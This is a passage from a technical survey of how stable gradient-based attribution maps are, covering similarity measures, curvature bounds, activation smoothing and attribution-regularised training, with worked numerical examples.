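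Two unrelated maps with $n$ features overlap by $k/n$ on average. This chance level is about 2% for 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph and 13% for 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so the same overlap is weaker evidence of similarity on MNIST. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares the explanations of different models instead of different inputs, reports overlap at 5, 10, 20 and 25% of the features. Overlap would rise with $k$ even for unrelated maps, which would overlap by those same four percentages on average.

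Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest. If $d_i$ is the change in the rank of feature $i$ and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's tau goes through all pairs of features instead. A pair is concordant if both maps give the higher score to the same feature, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

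$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both correlations run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, and unrelated maps average 0. Tau is easier to interpret, since a value of 0.5 means that the maps put 75% of feature pairs in the same order. Both correlations ignore the size of the scores and count every feature equally. Where most pixels in a photograph have scores near zero, their order may be little more than noise, which can lower the correlation even if the highest-scoring pixels stay the same.

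Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, but large scores dominate it. Its chance level is zero only if positive and negative scores balance out, but gradient maps often show absolute values. Two unrelated maps filled with the absolute values of Gaussian noise have a cosine similarity of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64.

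None of the four measures uses the position of a pixel, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave every result unchanged. The measures can therefore penalize a bright spot that moves by one pixel as much as one that moves to the opposite corner.

### A map that moves by one pixel

An attribution map ranks the eight pixels in a strip from 1 to 8, with 8 the most important. The map then shifts one pixel to the right, and the last pixel's rank wraps round to the first pixel.

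| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank after | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The top three pixels are 4, 5 and 6 before the shift and 5, 6 and 7 after it, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3. The squared rank changes add up to 40, which gives $\rho = 1-240/504\approx 0.52$. Of the 28 pairs, 21 keep their order and 7 reverse it, so $\tau=14/28=0.5$. If we use the ranks as scores, the cosine similarity is $184/204\approx 0.90$. Subtracting the average rank first lowers it to 0.52, the same value as $\rho$, because Spearman's rho is the cosine similarity of the centred ranks.

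A viewer would see nearly the same map, with a bright patch that has a sharp left edge and fades to the right. Most of the loss in rho comes from pixel 4, which falls from rank 8 to rank 3 because of that edge. Speckled gradient maps have many such edges.

Suppose we now count a top pixel as kept if a top pixel of the other map lies within one pixel of it. Pixel 4 is next to pixel 5, so all three top pixels are kept and the overlap returns to 3/3.

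### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath and colleagues argued in a 2024 AAAI paper that top-k overlap penalises small local shifts far too heavily, and that this makes random noise look like a strong attack. In their examples of flower photographs, an attack left an overlap of only 0.04 to 0.45, although the changes in the maps stayed within the flower.

Their alternative, LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), adds the tolerance of the last example. Let $N_w(S)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of some pixel in $S$, which puts a square window of side $2w+1$ around each one. The two versions are

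$$\text{LENS-prec}=\frac{|S_k\cap N_w(T_k)|}{k},\qquad \text{LENS-recall}=\frac{|T_k\cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}.$$

LENS-prec is the share of old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and LENS-recall is the share of new top pixels that have an old one nearby. Both are worth reporting because they can differ. Suppose the original map divides its top pixels evenly between two flowers, and the new map puts them all on the first. Every new top pixel may be close to an old one, so recall can be 1, but precision falls to about half because no new top pixels are near the second flower. With $w=0$, both equal ordinary top-k overlap, and increasing $w$ never lowers them.

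For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average the scores within each window, then rank the averages. On the eight-pixel strip, using the ranks as scores and $w=1$, this raises rho from 0.52 to 0.66. They also proved that the averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so any proven limit on how much a gradient map can change also holds for the smoothed map.

The tolerance raises the scores considerably. Kamath and colleagues ran the top-k attack against Integrated Gradients on ordinarily trained networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Top-100 overlap was near 40%, while LENS-prec with a one-pixel tolerance was above 90%. They also tested Integrated Gradients on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using random noise instead of the attack. Top-1,000 overlap was 26%, and a three-pixel tolerance raised it to 71%.

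They made a second change because the top pixels often crowd into one small area even when several parts of the object matter. Their procedure picks the pixel with the highest score, rules out its neighbours, picks the highest of those that remain, and so on until it has $k$ pixels. This alters the explanation as well as the measure, since the reader now gets a different set of pixels. For one flower, the steps worked out as follows:

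| Pixels compared | No tolerance | Within 2 pixels, recall | Within 2 pixels, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 spaced apart | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

On ImageNet, the spacing and the three-pixel tolerance together raised the result for random noise to 0.84.

### What a tolerance can hide

A tolerance also raises the score of unrelated maps. With $w=3$, each top pixel has a window of 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over an ImageNet photograph, their windows would cover just over 60% of it, raising the chance level from 2% to that figure. If both results are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the plain overlap of 0.26 and the tolerant overlap of 0.71 both become about 0.25, so by this measure the tolerance adds almost nothing.

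The flower's score of 0.95 shrinks in the same way. In a 128 by 128 pixel image, 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would score about 0.79 with a two-pixel tolerance. They would score even higher if they had to stay apart, because their windows would overlap less. More of the improvement remains for the MNIST digits. A one-pixel tolerance raises their chance level from 13% to about 70%, but after rescaling, the improvement from 40% to 90% is still an improvement from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

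These chance levels assume that the top pixels are scattered across the image. Top pixels that cluster together cover less of the image, which lowers the chance level for a randomly placed map. However, two maps that both concentrate on the centre of the image will match more often. A fairer baseline would compare each map with one of similar texture from another photograph.

In medical images, a tolerance can hide important changes in an attribution map. A chest X-ray is about 35 cm wide. At 224 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.6 mm, and a 6 mm nodule is about four pixels wide. With a three-pixel tolerance, a bright spot in the map can move from the middle of the nodule to the tissue beside it and still receive the full score. Even a one-pixel tolerance may be too much for a thin fracture line. The right tolerance depends on the smallest structure that would change the reader's decision,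 so fracture X-rays need a different tolerance from flower photographs.

Kamath and colleagues tested their measure against human judgement by showing people two maps of the same flower photograph, one of them made after noise or an attack had altered the photograph. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the three-pixel measure and 30% with top-k overlap. But the 70% includes answers from people who found the maps different but still related to the image, and from people who preferred the map of the perturbed image. The survey therefore supports the claim that altered maps often still look reasonable, but doesn't show that people regard the two maps as the same.

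The tolerant scores also come from attacks designed to lower a different measure. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack to lower LENS-prec directly, it became weaker, even by that measure. They take this to mean that attacks on tolerant measures need new ideas. Until stronger attacks exist, a high LENS score is weak evidence that a map can resist a determined attacker.

Their conclusion that the fragility is an effect of the measures is too strong, because the deliberate attacks of 2017 did much more damage than random noise and sometimes moved a map off the object. But the criticism is right about absolute levels of overlap. An overlap of 0.3 can mean that the top pixels moved by two pixels or that they moved to another part of the picture. A tester can distinguish these cases by reporting the overlap at several tolerances.

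### From a ranking to an angle

Kendall's tau is hard to use as a training goal because it is a count. It stays constant when the scores change slightly and jumps when two of them change places. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't tell gradient descent which way to adjust the network. Top-k overlap has the same defect, which is why the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues lowers the total score of the original top pixels instead.

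Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, proposed cosine similarity as a smooth substitute for Kendall's tau. They showed that the expected value of tau rises with cosine similarity, and concluded that the direction of the attribution vector is what matters for attribution robustness. A network can then learn to keep the angle between two attributions small.

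A standard result in statistics illustrates the connection. If the two scores of each feature are independent draws from a pair of normal distributions with mean zero and correlation $r$, the cosine similarity over many features is close to $r$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r .$$

A cosine similarity of 0.5 then goes with an expected tau of 0.33, and 0.9 goes with 0.71.

This relationship holds on average but can fail badly for a single pair of maps. Changing four features' scores from $(100,3,2,1)$ to $(100,1,2,3)$ gives a cosine similarity of 0.9996 but a tau of 0, because half the pairs reverse order. Changing the original scores to $(4,3,2,1)$ instead lowers the cosine similarity to 0.76 but leaves tau at 1. Attribution maps often have a few very large scores and many small ones, so training can increase cosine similarity without fixing the order of the small scores, which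 may be acceptable for someone reading a heat map.

### How far down a ranking holds

LIME and KernelSHAP use random sampling, so features with close scores may swap places in the ranking between runs even when the input is unchanged. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando look for the point in the ranking beyond which the order is no longer reliable.

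They run the method many times on one input, treat each feature's scores as a distribution, and rank the features by their average score. For two features whose scores have densities $p$ and $q$, the separation is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When both are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, this becomes

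$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A gap of one standard deviation gives a separation of 0.55, two give 0.81 and four give 0.98.

An attribution is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features among which every pair has a separation of at least a threshold $l$. The paper's verbal explanation mentions only neighbours in the ranking, which is a weaker condition than its formula. For example, a feature with very steady scores can rank between two features with widely varying scores and be separated from both, even though the scores of those two overlap almost completely.

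Conti and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. DiCE explains a prediction by showing altered inputs that would change it. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave almost the same scores every time, so features next to each other in its ranking were fully separated. On heart-disease records classified by a random forest, SHAP's ranking stayed stable at least as far down as LIME's for 74% of the inputs, and LIME's stayed stable at least as far down as SHAP's for 36%, with ties counted for both.

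The separation shows how far to trust the order from a single run, but it understates the reliability of the averaged ranking, which is the one the definition uses. With Gaussian scores and a gap of one standard deviation, a single run puts two features in the right order about 76% of the time and the average of 50 runs almost always does, although the separation is 0.55 in both cases.

The input gradient involves no sampling, so each score's distribution is a single point. Any two different scores are then fully separated, and the whole ranking counts as stable even though an attack can rearrange it. Testers could adapt the calculation to ordinary noise by running the method on slightly perturbed inputs instead of repeating it on the same one.

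### Whether the top word stays on top

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied top-k overlap with $k=1$ to language models. They measured the flip rate, the share of texts in which the most important word changes after an edit. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, two small classifiers from before 2020, with four much larger text-generating models released in 2024.

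Their attribution method removes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It needs no gradients, so it also works on models available only through an interface. The edits swapped or deleted letters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled words within a short stretch, or translated the text into German and back. Each edit except translation affected 5, 10 or 20% of the letters or words. These changes are visible and sometimes remove information, so the study tests sensitivity to ordinary errors and rewording, not to imperceptible changes.

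With 200 texts from each of three datasets, covering film reviews and news topics, there were 64,800 comparisons:

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 |
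| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The gap also appears in comparisons of the five most important words. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sets, so two sets of five that share four words score 0.67. BERT and RoBERTa averaged about 0.6, and the larger models averaged 0.85 to 0.89.

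The way the study counts a flip may explain part of the gap. Its formula compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. If the code does the same, deleting the first word of a review moves every later word up one place, so a flip is counted even when the top word is unchanged. Consistent with this, BERT and RoBERTa had an average flip rate of 0.83 after word deletion and 0.69 after shuffling, but only about 0.03 after synonym replacement, which keeps each word in its place. Translating the text into another language and back also gave about 0.03, which is surprisingly low whether the code compares positions or words, since translation can rearrange a whole sentence.

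The tie-breaking rule could also favour the large models. When several words share the highest score, the leftmost one counts as the top word. If a model is so certain that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, every word scores zero, and the top word is in the first position both before and after the edit. Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases with an unchanged label to rule out effects of high confidence, but this would not remove these ties.

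RoBERTa kept its label in every reported case on all three datasets, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words from short film-review snippets. A classifier that gave every text the same label would do that too, and the paper reports no accuracy figures that would rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's architecture from that of its size, because the smallest text-generating model is more than 50 times as large as RoBERTa. Until someone matches the words instead of their positions and reports the ties and accuracies, the flip rates are weak evidence that larger models have steadier explanations.

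## Why gradient attributions change quickly: input curvature

Input curvature is the rate at which the gradient of a network's output changes as the input changes. It accounts for much of the instability described so far, so one possible remedy is to smooth the network's activation functions.

### The Hessian times the perturbation

Let $S(x)$ be the score of the predicted class for an input with $d$ features. The input Hessian $\nabla^2 S(x)$ is a $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for features $i$ and $j$ is the rate at which feature $i$'s gradient score changes as feature $j$ moves. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

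$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx \nabla^2 S(x)\,\delta .$$

If $S$ is twice differentiable, replacing the Hessian at $x$ with its average along the segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$ makes the equation exact. The gradient therefore can't change by more than the length of $\delta$ times the largest Hessian norm on that segment.

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its input gradient never changes. Its Integrated Gradients scores, $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, are slightly less steady because they change linearly with the input.

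Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the simplest model that an attack on the gradient could disturb, and chose a single neuron, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $H''(w\cdot x)\,ww^\top$. To first order, the relative change in feature $i$'s score is

$$\frac{(\nabla^2 f\,\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i}=(w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{H''(w\cdot x)}{H'(w\cdot x)} .$$

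With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the largest $w\cdot\delta$ is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which the attacker reaches with the same shift that works against a linear classifier's score. If the Euclidean length of $w$ stays fixed as the number of features $d$ grows, $\|w\|_1$ can grow as fast as $\sqrt d$. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so if the weights are equal in size, the largest $w\cdot\delta$ is seven times as large. If the signs of $\delta$ are random, the terms of $w\cdot\delta$ mostly cancel, and its typical size is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ in any dimension. This fits the finding that deliberate attacks do much more damage than random noise.

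But the growth with dimension depends on the norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ allows a Euclidean step of up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so an attacker can take a longer step on a larger image. Under a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, the largest possible $w\cdot\delta$ is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which has no factor of $d$.

A more serious problem is that the right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$, so every score changes by the same percentage. Ghorbani and colleagues compared normalised maps. Their one-neuron model therefore predicts no change in the quantity they measured.

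### What one neuron can do

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for the same model that doesn't rely on the first-order approximation. Write $s=w\cdot x$ and $\tilde s=w\cdot\tilde x$. The two gradients are $H'(s)\,w$ and $H'(\tilde s)\,w$, so they differ in length by $|H'(\tilde s)-H'(s)|\,\|w\|$. By the mean value theorem, the difference in slopes equals $H''(\xi)(\tilde s-s)$ for some $\xi$ between $s$ and $\tilde s$. Since $|\tilde s-s|=|w\cdot(\tilde x-x)|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|\tilde x-x\|$,

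$$\|\nabla f(\tilde x)-\nabla f(x)\|\le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|\tilde x-x\| .$$

The weight norm appears squared because $w$ both converts the input change into a change in $s$ and multiplies the resulting change in slope.

For Integrated Gradients with baseline $x'$, the matching bound is

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|\le\Big(\sup_z|H'(z)|\,\|w\|+\tfrac12\sup_z|H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-x'\|\Big)\|\tilde x-x\| .$$

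The $H'$ term arises because IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which changes with the input. The factor of one half comes from averaging along the path, since points near the baseline hardly move when the input does. The distance $\|x-x'\|$ is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image with a typical brightness of 0.5 and a black baseline, though Bhusal and colleagues call the dependence on it benign. The large distance doesn't make IG less stable than the gradient, because multiplying by it also enlarges the scores.

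As an example, take $w=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the softplus activation

$$H(s)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta s}\big)$$

with sharpness $\beta=10$. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-\beta s})$, and its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, here 2.5, so the bound on the ratio is $2.5\times 25=62.5$. Start where $w\cdot x=0$ and take a step of length 0.02 along $w$, which raises $w\cdot x$ to 0.1. The slope rises from 0.5 to 0.731 and the gradient goes from $(1.5,\,2)$ to about $(2.19,\,2.92)$. That is a change of about 1.16, or about 58 times the length of the step. The first-order rule predicts a change of 1.25.

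This attribution is very unstable by an absolute measure such as the local Lipschitz estimate. But both scores grew by 46%, so the second feature still has four sevenths of the total, and normalised scores, top-k overlap and rank correlation are unchanged. The neuron's output nearly doubled, from 0.069 to 0.131. This gradient can change only if $w\cdot x$ changes, which also changes the output. A single neuron can therefore explain a change in the size of a gradient, but not a change in ranking or an attack that alters the attribution while leaving the output unchanged.

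### Reordering the features

A second neuron is enough to produce both effects. With several hidden neurons, each with an output weight $v_j$, the score is $f(x)=\sum_j v_jH(w_j\cdot x)$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,H'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j .$$

Each neuron has its own pattern of scores, $w_j$, and the slopes determine how much each pattern contributes. A perturbation can raise one neuron's slope and lower another's. Take two neurons with weights $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$, output weights of 1 and the same softplus as before, and move the input from $(0.01,\,-0.01)$ to $(-0.01,\,0.01)$, a distance of about 0.028.

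| | Gradient before | Gradient after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | (1.50, 2.00) | (2.19, 2.92) | 0.069 | 0.131 |
| Two neurons | (3.11, 1.89) | (1.89, 3.11) | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The two features swap places, although the output is exactly the same at both inputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues analysed networks of this form, assuming that the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal. The direction that changes the gradient fastest is then the weight vector of the neuron with the largest $|v_jH''(w_j\cdot x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The direction that changes the score fastest is the gradient itself, which combines the weight vectors of all the neurons. If a hundred neurons contribute equally to the gradient, the two directions are about 84 degrees apart. This agrees with their measurements on CIFAR-10, where the two directions were nearly orthogonal, and it explains how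 an attacker can change the attribution map without changing the prediction.

Whether two features actually swap also depends on how far apart their scores were. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, work with the gap between the scores of features $i$ and $j$. To first order, a perturbation changes the gap by the difference between rows $i$ and $j$ of the Hessian, multiplied by $\delta$. Within an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the order is therefore safe as long as

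$$\text{gap}_{ij}>\epsilon\,\big\|(\nabla^2S)_i-(\nabla^2S)_j\big\|_2 .$$

Two features keep their order if their attribution scores move together, even when the Hessian is large. If the scores are almost tied, even a small Hessian can reorder them. Chen and colleagues conclude that reducing the Hessian's norm isn't enough to protect a ranking. In one of their image examples, the perturbed map closer in distance to the original kept only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the one further away kept 92%.

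They also state a lower bound on the average gap over a neighbourhood, but it uses only the Hessian at $x$. The bound can therefore fail if the gradient is steady at $x$ but turns sharply nearby, as it does in ReLU networks.

### Kinks

The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. The gradient of a ReLU network's class score is therefore constant within each region between kinks and jumps at the borders. The score's Hessian is zero at almost every input, so the first-order rule predicts no change in the gradient, even for a step that crosses a border. For example, when a ReLU neuron with $w=(3,4)$ switches on, its gradient goes from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$, however short the step.

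The argument from dimension is stronger here than for a single neuron. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can switch any first-layer neuron for which $|w_j\cdot x|$, including any bias, is less than $\epsilon\|w_j\|_1$. If $\|w_j\|_1$ grows with the number of features, the attacker can switch more neurons. Switching neurons with different weight vectors changes the mixture of patterns in the gradient, which can reorder the features in the attribution map.

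Kinks also make the attack harder to compute. An attacker who follows the derivative of the change in the map needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero for ReLU networks. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus while searching for the perturbation and found that the resulting images also worked against the original ReLU network.

A defender can use the same replacement. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 for every $\beta$, and $\beta$ only sets how abruptly it rises. At $\beta=10$, the slope goes from 0.12 to 0.88 as $s$ goes from −0.2 to 0.2, while at $\beta=1$, $s$ has to go from −2 to 2 for the same rise. In the example with $w=(3,4)$, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 reduces the change in the gradient from 1.16 to about 0.12. A perturbation large enough to carry $s$ across the whole transition would still change the slope from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

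### The geometric bound

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map almost freely. They took a target map $A^t$ from another image and searched for an altered input that minimises

$$\|A(\tilde x)-A^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(\tilde x)-g(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the network's vector of outputs and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalises a change in them. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the attribution map of a cat. They ran 100 such attacks on each of six attribution methods, using ImageNet photographs and VGG-16, a standard pre-trained image classifier. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and their maps closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. Three other network architectures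 gave comparable results.

Because the score of the predicted class hardly changes, the original and altered images lie on almost the same surface of equal output. The input gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction can change along the surface only if the surface bends. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient of that class score divided by its own length, which removes any change in overall size. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that two nearby inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ on the same surface satisfy

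$$\|n(x)-n(\tilde x)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(x,\tilde x)\le\beta\,C\,d_g(x,\tilde x).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's strongest curvature near $x$, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs that stays on the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on how short the gradient can become. The theorem assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive value and that the nearby part of the surface is connected.

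The proof relates this curvature to the Hessian. In any direction along the surface, the curvature is, up to sign, the second derivative of the score divided by the length of the gradient, so the same Hessian turns a short gradient further than a long one. For a single neuron, the surfaces of equal output are flat, so $\lambda_{\max}$ and the bound are both zero, and the gradient's direction does not change. In the two-neuron example, the curvature reaches about 17.1 and the path along the surface is about 0.0286 long, so the bound on the change in $n$ is 0.49. The actual change is 0.48.

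Two images can also be close in ordinary distance but far apart along a winding surface, and then even moderate curvature allows their attribution maps to differ greatly.

The version with $\beta C$ is far looser in a deep network. A follow-up, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, gives the underlying bound on the Hessian. For a fully connected softplus network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, it is

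$$\|\nabla^2 S\|_F\le\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\;\prod_{l\le m}\|W_l\|_F^2\prod_{l>m}\|W_l\|_F ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one layer and one neuron, this is the bound derived above. With sixteen layers, each with a weight norm of 2, and $\beta=1$, the last term alone comes to about a billion. Two unit vectors can never be more than 2 apart, so a bound that large excludes nothing.

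The formula is still useful because it shows that a designer might reduce the weights and $\beta$. Researchers have also built training penalties on the Hessian itself. The 2019 paper goes too far in claiming that smaller values of $\beta$ provably increase robustness. The proof shows that they lower an upper bound on the change, and the actual change may be far below that bound.

Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier offered, only as a suggestion, an upper bound that multiplies the layers' curvatures instead of adding up their contributions. This formula can't be right because a linear output layer has zero curvature, which would make the bound zero for any network that ends in one, however unstable its gradients.

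### Explaining a smoothed network

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a remedy called β-smoothing, which leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces ReLU with softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, only when computing the attribution. When they applied it to manipulated images, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps. This was an easy test because the attacks had targeted the unsmoothed maps. When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, these were still much more robust than the unsmoothed ones, and about as robust as SmoothGrad maps. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs a pass for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50.

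Softplus gradients resemble SmoothGrad in that the slope of softplus at a point equals the average slope of ReLU over random noise around that point, if the noise follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution. For the neuron with $w=(3,4)$, the softplus gradient at $\beta=10$ equals the ReLU gradient averaged over logistic noise along $w$ with a standard deviation of about 0.036. This equality holds only for a single layer, but Dombrowski and colleagues observed that the two methods give visually similar maps in deeper networks.

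In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, a reviewer objected that a smoothed map explains a different network from the one that made the prediction. The reviewer added that training with softplus from the start might not help, because the new network's Hessian bound would not necessarily be smaller. In their reply, also published by NeurIPS, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that they had not retrained any network, and agreed that $C$ depends on the weights. They answered the main objection with pixel flipping, a test that alters the highest-scored pixels first and records how the output changes. Smoothing improved the results, which is reasonable evidence that the smoothed map finds pixels that affect the network's output, but it doesn't show that the two networks compute the same thing.

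The gap between the smoothed network and the original also grows with depth. At an input of zero, ReLU outputs zero and softplus outputs $\ln 2/\beta$, so every layer adds a small positive offset. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the output of stacked softplus functions grows without limit. A chain of $n$ softplus functions alone, starting from zero, outputs $\ln(n+1)/\beta$, or about 2.8 after sixteen layers at $\beta=1$. The paper therefore adds a correcting term to the function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats the smoothed network as a surrogate for the original and measures the gap by comparing how much of each function consists of sharp, high-frequency changes.

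The remedy may do less for newer architectures. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that its benefit is unclear for vision transformers, which already use a smooth activation function called GELU. The second derivative of GELU is at most about 0.8, the same as for softplus with $\beta\approx3.2$. Switching to softplus with $\beta=1$ would therefore lower the maximum by a factor of about three, whereas a ReLU network has no finite maximum. Mehrpanah and colleagues also argue that the robustness of maps made from attention weights is limited by the softmax step that makes the weights add up to one, not by input curvature. Smoother activations would therefore not be expected to steady those maps.

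## Training objectives that penalise changes in attribution

Replacing ReLU with softplus makes the attribution maps of an already trained network more stable. Attribution regularisation instead trains the network to have more stable attributions, by adding a term to the training loss that grows when they change. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early version, and later researchers have mostly built on it or compared their own versions with it.

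### The loss plus the size of an attribution

Ordinary training lowers the loss $\ell(x,y)$ at each training input. Chen and colleagues add the largest attribution that an attacker could produce nearby:

$$\rho(x,y)=\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\epsilon)}s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big).$$

Here $N(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of inputs within the budget, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $s$ turns a vector of attributions into a single size. Integrated Gradients has an unusual role in this formula. It explains the loss for the correct label $y$ instead of a class score, and its path runs from the original image $x$ to the altered image $x'$ instead of starting at a black baseline:

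$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\ell_y}(x,x')=(x'_i-x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial \ell_y\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

Each entry measures how much the change in one pixel contributed to the change in the loss.

The choice of $s$ determines what the penalty does. Suppose $s$ is the plain sum. By completeness, the attributions add up to $\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)$. With $\lambda=1$, the objective becomes

$$\ell(x,y)+\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)\big\}=\max_{x'}\ell(x',y),$$

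because $\ell(x,y)$ does not depend on $x'$ and cancels. The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises. Adversarial training is therefore a special case in which positive and negative attributions can cancel each other.

The $\ell_1$ norm adds up absolute values, so nothing cancels. It gives the objective that Chen and colleagues call IG-NORM:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\epsilon)}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1 .$$

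Suppose an altered image has attributions of $+2$ and $-2$ for its two pixels. The attributions sum to 0, so the loss is unchanged and adversarial training does not penalise the alteration. IG-NORM penalises it because the $\ell_1$ norm of the attributions is 4.

That comparison concerns a single altered image, but both objectives maximise over every image within the budget. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the changes to the two pixels as fractions of $\epsilon$, so that each lies between $-1$ and $1$. If the loss changes by $2a_1-2a_2$, the attributions at $(1,1)$ are $(2,-2)$. Reversing the change to the second pixel gives the image at $(1,-1)$, where the attributions are $(2,2)$ and their sum and norm are both 4. Adversarial training finds that image, so its maximum equals IG-NORM's.

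If the loss instead changes by $2a_1^2-2a_2^2$, the attributions at $(1,1)$ are again $(2,-2)$, but reversing a sign no longer raises the loss. The loss can rise by at most 2, at $(1,0)$, while the $\ell_1$ norm still reaches 4. With $\lambda=1$, the two objectives can differ only if the loss curves within the budget.

When the budget is very small, the loss is almost linear and the IG-NORM penalty approaches $\epsilon\lambda\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1$. Chen and colleagues obtain the same kind of term by approximating the path with a single point, and note that Drucker and LeCun proposed penalising the input gradient this way in 1992. At small budgets, IG-NORM therefore mainly penalises large input gradients rather than changes in the gradient.

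The penalty also differs from the change a user sees in the attribution map. For the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, the IG map is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(2,\,0.5)$, so a user sees no change when the input moves from one to the other. But the attributions along the direct path between these inputs are $(\tfrac34,-\tfrac34)$, which have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.5. The change in the map and the direct-path attributions both sum to the change in the output, which is zero here, but their individual entries differ.

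### A combined objective and the one-layer case

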